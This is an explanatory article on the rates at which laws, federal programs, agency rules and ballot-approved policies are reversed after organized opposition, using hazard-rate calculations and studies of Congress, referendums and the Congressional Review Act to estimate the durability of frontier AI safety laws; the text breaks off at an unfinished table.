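# How often enacted regulations are reversed after organized opposition, and what this suggests for AI safety laws

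## What counts as the reversal of a law, and how is a reversal rate measured?

A law is reversed when a later change removes most of its intended effect, whatever legal form the change takes. Australia's parliament repealed a carbon tax in 2014. In 2017, the US Congress kept the requirement that people carry health insurance but cut the penalty for violating it to zero. Other laws that passed despite fierce opposition have stayed in force for decades. Political scientists have tried to measure how often each outcome occurs, and much of that work covers US federal laws and agencies.

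The same question now arises for AI safety laws, especially frontier AI laws, which put safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Suppose a funder pays for a campaign to pass such a law, and the law passes over the objections of the companies it covers. Those companies still have lobbyists after it passes. Organized effort by opponents to undo or weaken a law after it passes is called counter-mobilization, and a funder who ignores it will overestimate the campaign's value. How much the funder should discount the law's expected value for the risk of reversal depends on what counts as a reversal, how likely one is in any given year, and how much good the law does before it happens.

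### The ways to undo a law

Take an invented state law. It obliges developers of the most capable AI models to publish a safety plan, to let outside auditors check it, and to report serious accidents within three days. The maximum fine is $1 million. Opponents could get rid of most of it in any of these ways:

| Form | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Full repeal | The legislature removes the law and puts nothing in its place that does the same job | A new majority strikes the whole act from the state code |
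| Weakening | The law stays, with narrower duties, lower penalties or later dates | An amendment drops the outside audits |
| Penalty set to zero | The duty stays and the sanction goes | Developers must still report accidents, but the fine for silence is $0 |
| Postponement | Lawmakers move the start date | Duties due in 2028 move to 2031 |
| Replacement | A new law takes the old one's place | The new act asks only for a one-page summary of safety policy |
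| Override (preemption) | A higher level of government makes the law unenforceable | Congress bars states from regulating AI models |
| Court ruling | A court voids all or part of the law | A judge holds that forced publication of safety plans violates free speech |
| Expiry | The law reaches an end date in its own text and nobody renews it | The act has a five-year limit, and the legislature adjourns without extending it |
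| Non-enforcement | The text stays and officials stop applying it | The attorney general closes the unit that brought the cases |

The forms of reversal overlap. A replacement law can be a weaker version of the original under a new title, and postponing a law every year has nearly the same effect as repealing it.

Formal repeal of an entire statute is rare. Jordan Ragusa, a College of Charleston political scientist who has compiled data on major repeals by the US Congress, wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress* that lawmakers usually repeal or modify single provisions, often a tiny fraction of the original law. Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in 1988 and repealed major elements of it a year later, but left others in place. A count of repeals alone would also miss the reversal of Obamacare's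 insurance requirement. The federal government no longer charges anyone for going uninsured, but Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* classes the reduction of the penalty to zero as an amendment.

Non-enforcement is harder still to count, because it involves no vote and often has no clear date. Under the leading Supreme Court case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), US courts presume that they may not review an agency's refusal to prosecute. Deacon (2010), in *Deregulation Through Nonenforcement*, argued from examples in the George W. Bush administration that this presumption gives presidents who want to deregulate a reason to do so through enforcement practice, where the public cannot easily see it. According to Velikonja, in *Accountability for Nonenforcement*, *Heckler* generally protects even large shifts in enforcement from review, unless the agency adopts a forward-looking policy of not enforcing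 against a whole category of people. Datasets of repeals omit non-enforcement, so they understate how often laws lose their effect.

Researchers who study Europe often use a broader term, policy dismantling, which means cutting, reducing or removing existing policy. Gravey and Jordan, in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, borrow a scheme that includes "dismantling by default", in which a law stays the same but protects less because conditions change. This would happen to a law that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power if developers learned to build equally capable models with less. The scheme also includes "symbolic dismantling", in which politicians announce cuts but do not make them, so announcements are a poor guide to outcomes. In 1992 the British government listed 37 existing European directives and regulations to dismantle. The European Commission's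 own list contained 20 proposals for new laws and no law already in force. Gravey and Jordan found no significant dismantling of EU environmental policy between 1992 and 2016, despite repeated demands for it.

### Coding the outcome

Five codes are enough to sort the cases:

- A law is *intact* if its main duties still apply on their original terms or on stricter ones. Failed repeal bills, failed lawsuits and campaign promises do not change this code.
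- It is *weakened* if the law or a substitute remains in force with narrower duties, lower penalties, later dates or little enforcement.
- It is *fully repealed* if it has left the books and no substitute does the same job. Expiry without renewal belongs here, and so does a court ruling that voids the whole law, since neither leaves anything to enforce.
- It is *overridden* if a higher level of government has made it unenforceable, whether by a new statute or through a court ruling that the higher law takes precedence.
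- *Later restored* is an addition to any of the previous three codes, for a law that comes back in its old form or an equivalent one.

Full repeals and overrides count as reversals. A weakened law counts only if the change removed most of the intended effect, which can be hard to judge. Cutting the penalty to zero usually qualifies, but delaying the law by six months does not. A law that is later restored still counts as reversed, though restoring it limits the damage. For example, a law that was out of force for two years in ten lost about a fifth of its value.

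These choices can change a reversal rate substantially. In a study of landmark US laws from 1951 to 2006, Ragusa counted a law as repealed once Congress had formally repealed at least one of its provisions. His 2010 LegBranch post, *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"*, used that definition to make forecasts for the new health care law. It estimated a 52% chance of some repeal in the next Congress if Republicans won only the House and 59% if they won both chambers. If Republicans had unified control after 2012, the chance rose to 69% for the Congress that followed. Ragusa warned that the law's size drove these figures, because he assumed it had about 1,300 separate provisions and the repeal of any one would count. It would therefore be a serious mistake to read 52% as the chance that the whole law would be repealed.

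Studies of government agencies have a similar problem, because counts of terminated agencies overstate how many of their policies ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted an agency as terminated if it had lost its name, location and function, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for instance, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions.

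### Base rates and hazard rates

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. If legislatures reversed 12 of 80 comparable laws within ten years, the ten-year base rate is 15%. The comparable cases are called the reference class, and much of the disagreement about any base rate is about which cases belong in it. Ragusa reported in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) that tax laws are among the laws Congress is most likely to repeal, and that it often repeals wartime laws soon after the war ends. A reference class of mostly tax and wartime laws would probably overstate the risk to a safety law, while a class of all enacted laws would probably understate it because many laws have no organized opponents.

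The safest way to choose laws for the sample is by facts an observer could have known on the day each law passed, such as a close vote or an industry campaign against the bill. Choosing laws because opponents later campaigned for repeal partly selects for the outcome being measured.

The reversal rate also depends on whether it is measured per repeal attempt or per law. Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeal bills were less likely to become law than four other types of bill. They measured success per attempt, but a funder needs the rate per law, because opponents can try again every session. Between 2011 and 2014, for example, the House voted more than 50 times to repeal or alter the health care law.

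A base rate also needs a time span, since 15% over five years and 15% over fifty describe very different risks. The hazard rate deals with this. It is the chance that a law still in force will fall in the next year, or in some other set period. With a yearly hazard of *h*, a law survives one year with probability 1 − *h* and survives *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of reversal within *T* years is therefore

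1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

If 1% of laws are reversed each year, about 10% will have been reversed after ten years. At 5% a year, the total is about 40%. This is less than the 50% that adding the yearly rates would give, because each year's 5% applies only to the laws that have not yet been reversed.

| Yearly hazard | Reversed within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Share of ten-year value lost |
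|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 10% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 24% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 41% |

The last column is closer to what the funder wants to know. It assumes that the law provides the same benefit each year for ten years, that a reversal is total and permanent, and that the law provides no benefit in the year it is reversed. The write-off is well below the chance of reversal because a law reversed in its eighth year has already provided seven years of benefits. The assumption of equal yearly benefits may not suit AI safety. If nearly all of a law's value lay in its tenth year, when the models it covers might be far more capable, the write-off at a 5% hazard would be the full 40%.

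In practice, the hazard also changes as a law ages. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of termination for US agencies peaks about five years after their creation. For landmark laws, Ragusa found that the risk peaks at around ten years and then declines. The calculation still works if each year has its own hazard. The chance of surviving is then (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) and so on up to year *T*. A single average rate leaves out the timing, which matters because a law reversed early loses more years of benefit than one reversed late.

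### Famous repeals and forgotten survivals

The cases that come to mind first are a bad sample for estimating how often laws are reversed. No government publication lists the repeals Congress has enacted, so Ragusa and Birkhead searched historical newspapers, reference volumes and other texts of each period. This kind of search works best for repeals that attracted attention at the time.

In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) deliberately selected the most extreme fights by looking for spikes in the number of *New York Times* articles that contained both "Congress" and "repeal". This left three major domestic repeal drives since 1900, against Prohibition, a clause of the Taft–Hartley labor law and the Affordable Care Act. Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded. Mayhew and Yan also found several dozen other calls for repeal in the major parties' platforms, most of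 them now forgotten. One success in three is therefore not a base rate, which would have to include those laws and the ones whose opponents never got a call for repeal into a platform.

A sample can also leave out agencies that were abolished. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of US agencies found, by Lewis's account, only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or about 6%. Kaufman looked at agencies that existed in 1923 and at those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that were created and abolished between those years. Lewis instead started from the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the government's own manual, excluding a few types. Of those 426 agencies, 251 no longer existed by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article prints 62%. Kaufman's omission of short-lived agencies explains only part of the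 gap between 6% and 59%, because he also covered only executive departments, where agencies may be less likely to be abolished, and Lewis included agencies that Congress or the president had designed to be temporary.

The remedy is to start with a complete set of laws and find out what happened to each one. The set might be every law of one type passed in a given period, or a list that someone made for another purpose. For his study of landmark laws, Ragusa tracked every law on a list that the political scientist David Mayhew had already compiled.

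### Laws that are still young

Even a complete set of laws includes recent ones that may yet be reversed. Statisticians call these cases censored because observation stops before their outcome is known. Counting them as survivals lowers the measured reversal rate.

In a hypothetical set of 20 laws, ten passed 15 years ago, and legislatures have since reversed four of them, after 3, 6, 9 and 12 years. The other ten passed last year and all still stand. The simple share reversed is 4 in 20, or 20%, but this mixes laws passed 15 years ago with laws that have been at risk for only one year. A better method divides the number of reversals by the total years the laws were at risk. The four reversed laws contribute 30 years, the six older laws still in force contribute 90, and the ten newer laws contribute 10. Four reversals in 130 law-years give a hazard of about 3.1% a year, or 27% over a decade.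 This is close to the record of the older laws, three of which were reversed within their first decade.

Lewis's data contain 251 terminations in 6,550 yearly observations of agencies, so the same division gives an average hazard of about 3.8% a year. By Lewis's figures, 38% of the agencies still existed when the data ended. Standard hazard models assume that all of these will eventually be terminated, but Lewis acknowledged that some may never be. As a check, he reran the model as if the survivors had lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of an agency's fixed traits shrank but remained statistically significant.

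Censoring is most severe for new laws, such as those on AI safety. Suppose ten AI safety laws have each been in force for one year and none has been reversed. If each law actually had a 5% chance of reversal each year, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing no reversals in the first year, and about four of the ten laws would be expected to be reversed within a decade.

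## How often are enacted laws repealed?

Congress rarely repeals an entire law, though it often changes part of one. About 1% of federal programs end in a given year, and four or five times as many end or are restructured. In US states, just under 80% of the policies that voters narrowly approved are still in force a century later. These figures are based on different definitions of repeal, and none is limited to laws that had organized opponents.

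### The repeal of a single provision

Ragusa's 2010 study comes closest to following a complete set of important US statutes from enactment onward. He looked up each landmark law on Mayhew's list in the legal database Westlaw and counted the formal repeal of any one provision as a repeal. He explained on LegBranch that he wanted to model a later coalition's decision to undo its predecessors' work, not how much of that work it undid. He considered counting repealed provisions conceptually problematic. Provisions do differ greatly in importance, since one clause may set a law's main duty while twenty others define terms.

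Ragusa's definition of repeal includes some very small changes. Section 9006 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, required businesses to file a tax form for any vendor from whom they bought more than $600 of goods. Democrats were already discussing repealing the section in the summer of 2010, and Congress did so in April 2011. Under this definition, the Affordable Care Act counts as repealed about a year after it passed.

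Large laws are also more likely than small ones to count as repealed under this definition. Suppose that each provision of a law has a 0.1% chance of being repealed during a two-year Congress, independently of the others. A law with 10 provisions then has about a 1% chance of losing at least one. With 100 provisions the chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. A short AI safety law would therefore have a much lower repeal rate than a huge spending act, even if each of its provisions were just as likely to be repealed.

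The more useful result for a funder is that the risk of repeal peaks around the fifth Congress after enactment, so a law that survives its first two or three years intact has not yet reached its most dangerous period. Ragusa therefore expected in 2010 that the health care law would be most at risk a decade later, and less so in the Congress that was about to begin.

In a 2025 essay, Ragusa described the pattern slightly differently, writing that repeals are most likely within ten years of passage and that the probability then drops dramatically. He applied this to two laws from 2022: the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidizes clean energy. He argued that if their core elements survived the Congress of 2025–26, the chance of repeal would drop dramatically in the next Congress. This is hard to reconcile with a ten-year window,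 because both laws will be less than five years old when that Congress begins.

Ragusa also gave both laws a good chance of surviving. Congress did not repeal the Inflation Reduction Act in 2025, but that July it ended several of the act's main clean-energy tax credits years early.

In the 2010 study, Ragusa also found that laws passed under divided government, when no party controls the presidency and both chambers, are more durable. The effect appeared only when he observed the laws for long enough. He also estimated that the hazard of repeal is 25% lower when government is divided during a later Congress, and 20% lower when the party that enacted the law still holds at least one chamber. These reductions are relative, so a 10% chance of repeal in one Congress would fall to 7.5% under divided government. It would fall to 6% under both conditions if the effects multiply, as they do in a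 standard hazard model.

More polarized Congresses also repealed less in Ragusa's model. This is plausible because a repeal bill usually needs some votes from the other party to overcome a Senate filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills. Health care laws seemed somewhat more resistant to repeal than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Eighty-nine major repeals

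Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) used a stricter standard than the repeal of a single provision. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, they catalogued 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. Their list includes many tax laws in the 1920s, the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and several New Deal statutes in the 1990s.

Turning the 89 repeals into a rate requires the number of laws that Congress could have repealed, and the rate varies widely depending on which laws are counted. *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94* covers 17,663 public laws enacted over 50 years, or about 700 per Congress. By that count, 1.3 major repeals per Congress is about one for every 540 new laws, or 0.2%. But most public laws are minor. About a fifth of those that Congress passed between 1877 and 1954 were pork-barrel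 measures, such as laws to build a single bridge or public building, which hardly anyone would campaign to repeal.

Landmark laws are a closer match for the laws on the repeal list. Mayhew originally counted 267 of them between 1947 and 1990, or about 12 per Congress, so 1.3 repeals per Congress would be about 11% of the number enacted. This is also a poor estimate, because some of the 89 repealed laws would not have made Mayhew's list and others were passed long before it starts. The share of major laws that Congress eventually repeals therefore remains very uncertain. Ragusa wrote only that repeals occur in every Congress and that they are far fewer than new statutes.

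A major repeal on this list may also leave much of a law standing. Three well-known repeals on the list come from the Republican Congresses of 1995 to 2000. The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial from investment banking and created federal deposit insurance. In 1999, Congress repealed the act's limits on affiliations between the two kinds of bank but kept the deposit insurance. In 1996, Congress replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash welfare program from 1935, with a program that has time limits and stricter work requirements. In 1995, it repealed the national speed limit of 1974. Only the speed limit is clearly a full repeal with no federal substitute.

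All three laws were also well past their tenth year when they were repealed. Glass–Steagall was 66 years old, the welfare program 61 and the speed limit 21. Old laws are still at risk, since even a small and falling yearly chance of repeal adds up over half a century.

Ragusa and Birkhead mainly studied when laws are repealed. They used a survival model, the method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with a disease, to compare two kinds of explanation. The first concerns lawmakers' preferences. At any time, a president's veto or a Senate filibuster would protect a range of existing policies from change, which political scientists call the gridlock interval. When an election shifts this interval, some laws fall outside it and lose their protection. The second concerns parties, particularly whether the majority's leaders can get their own bills onto the floor and hold their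 members together. Both had large effects, but the party factors had the largest.

Two of those factors stand out: party cohesion and whether the majority has recently returned to power after a long absence. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) measures cohesion by how often members of the same party vote against one another, and absence by the number of chambers the party failed to control over the previous ten years. A united party that returns to power after a long absence is more likely to repeal laws than either factor alone would predict.

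The paper's main example is the Congress elected in 1994, when Republicans won both chambers for the first time in four decades. For that Congress, the model predicted that a one-standard-deviation rise in Republican cohesion would increase the probability of repeal by 208%, which would turn a 1% chance into about 3%. For a majority that had held both chambers throughout the past decade, greater cohesion had no effect. Only a few majorities since 1877 have returned after such a long absence, so the size of the estimate probably depends heavily on a small number of Congresses.

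Unified control of the presidency and Congress was only a weak predictor of repeal. Ragusa also reported little evidence that repeals come from sincere attempts to fix defective laws, and dismissed most such claims by politicians as empty rhetoric. Congresses that pass many laws do not necessarily repeal many. A forecaster would therefore learn more about a law's risk of repeal from how long its opponents have been out of power and how united they are than from how well the law works.

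Repeals also come in bursts. Ragusa and Birkhead found clear spikes when united majorities returned to power, with quieter periods in between. An average yearly risk of repeal doesn't show this pattern. It also means that the risks to laws passed by the same party are linked. A funder who has supported five state or federal laws may therefore have spread the risk less than expected, because one election could endanger several of them.

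### Programs that end and programs that change

The list of major repeals doesn't show how many laws could have been repealed, but a comparable total is available for federal programs. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) followed 2,059 domestic programs that the US government established between 1971 and 2003, and recorded deaths separately from restructurings. A program is a smaller unit than a law, since one statute can create several programs and a program can outlive the statute that created it.

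About 1% of the programs ended each year. During a program's first decade, the yearly chance that it would end or be restructured was 4–5%. At these rates, about 10% of programs would end within ten years, and 34–40% would either end or be restructured. Counting restructuring therefore makes the ten-year figure up to four times as large.

Berry, Burden and Howell's rates imply that 56% of programs would change or die within 20 years at 4% a year, and 64% at 5%. These figures do not support their statement that every program can be expected to change or die in that time. The total stays below 100% because each year's rate applies only to the programs that remain. They may have meant that programs last 20 years on average, which a steady rate of 5% does imply, but that average includes some programs that last 40 or 60 years. For 99% of programs to change or die within 20 years, the rate would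 have to be about 21% a year.

The 60% figure assumes that the first decade's hazard continues through the second. If the hazard halved after ten years, the 20-year figure would be between 46% and 54%. For programs that ended altogether, a steady hazard of 1% a year gives 18% over 20 years.

The larger figures include many changes that are not reversals, because an agency can restructure a program to merge it with another or to expand it. The 4–5% is therefore an upper limit on the rate at which the average program lost most of its effect through death or restructuring, and the 1% is closer to a lower limit. Neither figure includes non-enforcement.

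Berry, Burden and Howell also found that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly affect how long programs last and how large they are. This fits with Ragusa and Birkhead's work, although the two teams studied different units and outcomes. Programs ended at a rate well below the 3.8% a year for Lewis's agencies, and some of those agencies' programs continued under a successor.

### Amendments in either direction

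Most changes to major laws come through amendment. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines how long significant US laws last before Congress amends them. It counts amendments that strengthened a law as well as those that weakened it, so its results do not show how often laws are reversed.

Maltzman and Shipan found that laws passed by diverse coalitions are less durable than laws passed by strong, unified ones. They argued that a unified coalition can write the policy it prefers and protect it from future change, while a mixed coalition has to settle for a bargain that its members may later want to reopen. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of enactment also affect how likely a law is to be amended, as do later political conditions and court decisions. In a later project, Maltzman and Shipan again found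 that Congress amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government.

This seems to contradict Ragusa, who found that laws passed under divided government are more durable. The two results can both be true, because Ragusa's is about repeal and the other is about amendment. A compromise between the parties may leave more issues for later Congresses to revise, while fewer members of either party want to repeal the law. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an AI safety law passed with support from both parties would be more likely to be amended but less likely to be repealed. Whether that is a good trade for a campaign depends on which provisions a later Congress would amend.

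Maltzman and Shipan also noted that the prospect of change can weaken compliance while a law is still in force. A firm that expects Congress to rescind or revise a law has less reason to invest in obeying it. For example, a developer that expected an audit requirement to be repealed within two years might hire a temporary contractor instead of building a permanent audit team. A funder would then lose some of the law's value before repeal, in addition to the years lost afterward.

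### What close referendums can measure

The studies of Congress follow laws that passed, so they cannot show what would have happened if those laws had failed. Many would probably have passed later anyway. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, addressed this problem by studying US referendums since 1900 that narrowly passed or failed. His paper covers more than 800 state policies, according to its abstract, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

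Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, a method for cases in which a fixed threshold decides who or what receives a treatment. Here the treatment is passage and the threshold is the share of votes needed to pass, usually 50%. The method works as follows:

1. Collect all the referendums whose result fell close to the threshold. Freitas-Groff used those within 2.5 percentage points, in a subset of states.
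2. Separate the measures that just passed from those that just failed. A measure with 50.3% support and one with 49.7% should be alike on average in popularity, subject and the strength of their opponents, because small accidents such as the weather on election day can decide votes this close.
3. Find out whether each policy was in force at a fixed later date, such as 20 years after the vote. This includes policies that failed at first and became law later.
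4. Estimate how the share of policies in force varies with the vote on each side of the threshold, and measure the jump at the threshold itself.
5. Repeat the comparison for other dates.

The jump is the estimated effect of passage. For a date *t* years after the vote, it is:

effect at *t* = share of narrow winners in force at *t* − share of narrow losers in force at *t*

The method would fail if campaigners could control the result precisely enough to push a measure just past the threshold for passing, because measures that narrowly passed would then differ systematically from those that narrowly failed. This is less of a worry in a statewide vote than in a legislature, where party leaders can count votes in advance and refuse to hold a vote they expect to lose.

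A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed a referendum were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Passing therefore raised the chance that a policy was in force by about 40 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives an effect of more than 40 points after 20, 40 and 100 years.

A little over 20% of narrowly approved policies are no longer in force after a century, which is slightly more than 0.2% a year if spread evenly over the period. The 80% survival rate overstates the effect of passage, because some of those policies would have come into force anyway. Of 100 policies that narrowly passed, about 80 remain after a century. If they had all narrowly failed, about 40 would still have been in force by then. The 40-point difference is the effect of the original vote, or about 40 policies in every 100.

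The day after a vote, the share of policies in force is close to 100 percentage points higher among those that passed than among those that failed. Over a century, that gap shrinks by about 20 points because legislatures, courts or voters undo policies that passed, and by about 40 points because policies that failed pass later. A funder who adjusts only for the risk of repeal will therefore overestimate the long-term effect of passing a policy.

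Land conservation campaigns can also recover after losing. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied referendums on funding to preserve open space. Places that narrowly rejected such a measure later passed about 0.28 more of them than places that narrowly approved one, or roughly one extra for every four narrow defeats.

Repeated votes also complicate the estimate. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity (2023)* explains that a place that narrowly rejects a proposal can vote on it again, so later differences between places that passed it and places that rejected it may reflect several votes. Those later votes belong in the estimate if the question is what happens when an existing proposal gets slightly more support, because supporters of a failed measure do try again. They are a problem if nobody else would have pursued the proposal.

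For that case, Freitas-Groff estimated an effect of around 60 percentage points, using a method from Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein (2010) that separates the effect of the first vote from the effects of later ones. The estimate assumes that passage has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one, which Freitas-Groff acknowledged is a fairly strong assumption. A funder could use the lower figure for an AI safety bill whose sponsors will reintroduce it every year, and something closer to 60 points for a bill that would be dropped if it failed.

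Freitas-Groff also compared his results with charitable funders' cost-effectiveness estimates, which had typically treated the passage of a policy as worth about five extra years of having it in place. He estimated that the effect has a half-life of about 50 years, and because it declines more slowly in later decades, he thought the average gain was probably at least 100 years. That average requires projecting beyond the data. Even the result for a hundred years after a vote can come only from referendums held by the early 1920s, when state politics was very different. He also cautioned that a policy can stop mattering while it is still in force, for example if transformative AI changes the conditions it was written for.

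The 80% may also include policies that were weakened, because Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if it or a version of it was still operating. A program whose scope a state had cut could count as a survival, even if the cut removed most of the intended effect. The study is therefore better evidence on whether policies disappear than on whether they keep their strength. For taxes and federal legislation, he found signs that failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form.

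The results were similar across policy subjects and political leanings. A policy's importance also made little difference, whether Freitas-Groff judged it on a five-point scale or used official forecasts of its effect on state budgets. Policies persisted less if they received more news coverage before the election cycle or directly affected more people, though he did not consider the effect dramatic. A frontier AI law that attracts national coverage and a well-funded opposition would still probably persist less than average.

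Freitas-Groff argues that few people try to reopen an issue because attention to it tends to peak around the vote and then fade. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds in response to a policy or that policies built their own support. He did find suggestive evidence that passing a policy provokes a small further reaction on the same policy.

Results from close votes might not apply to laws that pass by a wide margin. In a simulation that Freitas-Groff added to a later version of the paper, the effect of passage after 100 years was about 25% smaller for policies with more than 55% support, because popular proposals are more likely to pass eventually even if they fail at first. The pattern was broadly similar in smaller samples he collected of congressional legislation and of referendums in other countries, and in existing data on state legislation.

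### Why the figures differ

Expressed as yearly rates, the results still look far apart:

| Source | What the researchers followed | What counted as the event | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragusa (2010) | Landmark US laws | Repeal of at least one provision | Highest about ten years after passage |
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Acts of Congress since 1877 | A major repeal | About two repeals every three years, with no fixed number at risk |
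| Berry, Burden and Howell | US domestic programs | The program ended | About 1% |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | The same programs, in their first decade | The program ended or was restructured | 4–5% |
| Lewis | US government agencies | Loss of name, location and function | About 3.8% |
| Freitas-Groff | State policies that voters narrowly approved | No version of the policy in force | Slightly over 0.2%, averaged over a century |

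Much of the difference between these rates comes from measuring different outcomes. The three highest rates include changes that leave some or all of the original policy operating. The lowest counts only policies with no version still in place, and it is averaged over a hundred years, most of them long after the period in which Ragusa found that the risk of repeal was highest. The rates also cover different kinds of policy. A federal program can end because Congress stops funding it, while a policy that voters have written into a state constitution usually stays until the voters remove it.

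None of these samples isolates laws with organized opponents, which is the more serious problem for a funder. Berry, Burden and Howell included every domestic program, and many of those had no opponents. Ragusa studied landmark laws, but Congress passed some of them with large majorities. In a close referendum, almost half the voters were opposed, but an industry or a party did not necessarily keep fighting after the vote. Mayhew and Yan did choose their cases by the intensity of the opposition, but not to estimate a rate.

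A low average rate can hide a much higher risk for the minority of programs that face organized opposition. Suppose that 10% of programs have organized opponents and a 5.5% chance of ending each year, while the other 90% have a 0.5% chance. The average is then 1% a year, the same as the rate at which federal programs end, but 43% of the opposed programs would be gone within a decade, compared with 5% of the rest. The 1% average is equally consistent with opposition making no difference, so it cannot show whether opposition matters.

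The hazard for old laws may fall partly because the most vulnerable laws have already been repealed. In the same invented example, about two-thirds of the opposed programs would have ended after 20 years, and the average hazard among the surviving programs would have dropped from 1% to about 0.7%, even though no individual program had become safer. If this kind of sorting explains some of the decline that Ragusa observed after the tenth year, a law that still has determined opponents at that age may be in more danger than the curve suggests.

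## How often do referendums, new presidents and disapproval votes undo rules?

Voters have struck down about 65% of the state laws that opponents put on the ballot. Congress has used a fast-track procedure to cancel about 0.04% of the federal rules issued since 1996, and presidents have left about three-quarters of executive orders in place. Measures can be undone in all three ways without an ordinary repealing statute. The rates differ so widely mainly because some are calculated from all rules, while others include only rules that opponents were already close to reversing.

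### Veto referendums

In 23 states, citizens can collect signatures to force a public vote on a law the legislature has just passed. States held 530 of these veto referendums between 1906 and 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Of 25 veto referendums, Missouri voters have upheld the targeted legislation only once*. Voters struck down 344 of the laws, or 64.9%, and kept 186. Ballotpedia's *An analysis of the history of veto referendums in the U.S.* (2019) lists 521 votes and 340 laws struck down up to 2018. Voters have struck down four of the nine laws put to a vote since then, but nine votes are too few to show a trend.

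The 65% applies only to laws whose opponents got them onto the ballot. Collecting signatures takes a lot of money or volunteer time, so opponents have little reason to do it unless they expect to win. A Missouri petition in 2026 needs at least 106,384 valid signatures. Missouri voters have struck down 24 of the 25 laws they have voted on in this way, but there were no such votes in the 36 years before 2018, when they rejected a law against compulsory union dues. A law passed in Missouri during those years had almost no chance of being struck down this way, despite the state's 96% rate.

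California has held more veto referendums than most states. Its voters struck down 29 of the 50 laws (58%) put to them this way between 1912 and 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *How many veto referendums have there been in California*. That is about one law every four years, and the legislature passes hundreds a year, so voters have struck down fewer than one in a thousand of the state's laws.

To estimate the risk to a particular law, a funder has to multiply two chances:

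chance that voters undo the law = chance that a petition qualifies × chance that voters then reject the law

If a petition has a 20% chance of qualifying and the historical 65% holds, the risk of reversal is 13%. If an industry has already promised to pay for the signatures, the chance of qualifying might be 80%, which would raise the risk to 52%. The 65% may not hold for a given law. In California a "yes" vote keeps the law, so voters who choose "no" when they are unsure help its opponents.

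A petition can also delay a law that voters end up keeping. In Maine, a successful petition against a law that has not yet taken effect suspends it until the vote, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Maine Laws Suspended by People's Veto*. California has the same rule. Its legislature banned the sale of most flavored tobacco in 2020, but a petition paid for by tobacco companies suspended the ban until voters approved it in November 2022.

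Legislators can sometimes block a veto referendum when they draft a bill. Colorado exempts any bill with a "safety clause", which declares the bill necessary for the immediate preservation of public peace, health and safety. Most Colorado bills included the clause automatically from the mid-1930s, according to Ballotpedia's *How many veto referendums have there been in Colorado*, but since 1997 the sponsor has had to ask for it. Opponents can still use a ballot initiative, which proposes a new law, to repeal an existing one, as opponents of Washington state's carbon price tried to do in 2024.

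### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 applies to federal agency rules. An agency must send each new rule to Congress, whose members then have 60 working days to introduce a disapproval resolution. If the Senate acts within that period, opponents cannot filibuster the resolution, so it needs only a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Senators can debate it for at most ten hours. They cannot amend it, so Congress must cancel the whole rule or leave it alone.

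If the president signs the resolution, the agency must treat the rule as if it had never taken effect. The act also bars the agency from issuing another rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it. A later administration can try again after an ordinary repeal, so this bar could make a disapproval much more lasting. The bar's scope is still uncertain, and one federal appeals court has read it narrowly, according to *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, an essay in The Regulatory Review co-written by Richard Revesz, a law professor who under President Biden ran the White House office that reviews agency rules.

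The president's signature is the main obstacle, because presidents seldom agree to cancel their own agencies' work. But if an agency submits a rule in the last 60 working days of a session, the next Congress gets a new chance to review it, so a new president and an allied Congress can cancel the previous administration's late rules. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* counts 42 cancelled rules by December 2025. Congress and a new or returning president of the same party cancelled 41 of them in the president's first year: one in 2001, 15 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. The other was a 2013 guidance document on car loans, cancelled in 2018. Presidents have vetoed 17 other resolutions.

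The total for 2026 is almost certainly higher than 42. By April, both chambers had voted to cancel a 2023 order protecting about 225,500 acres of Minnesota land from mining, and Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026) reported that the resolution was awaiting President Trump's signature. On December 2, the Senate's schedule included another resolution, against a federal decision on California's pollution standards for ships in port, according to Newsroom America.

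The cancellation rate depends almost entirely on what the 42 is divided by:

| Rules cancelled | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
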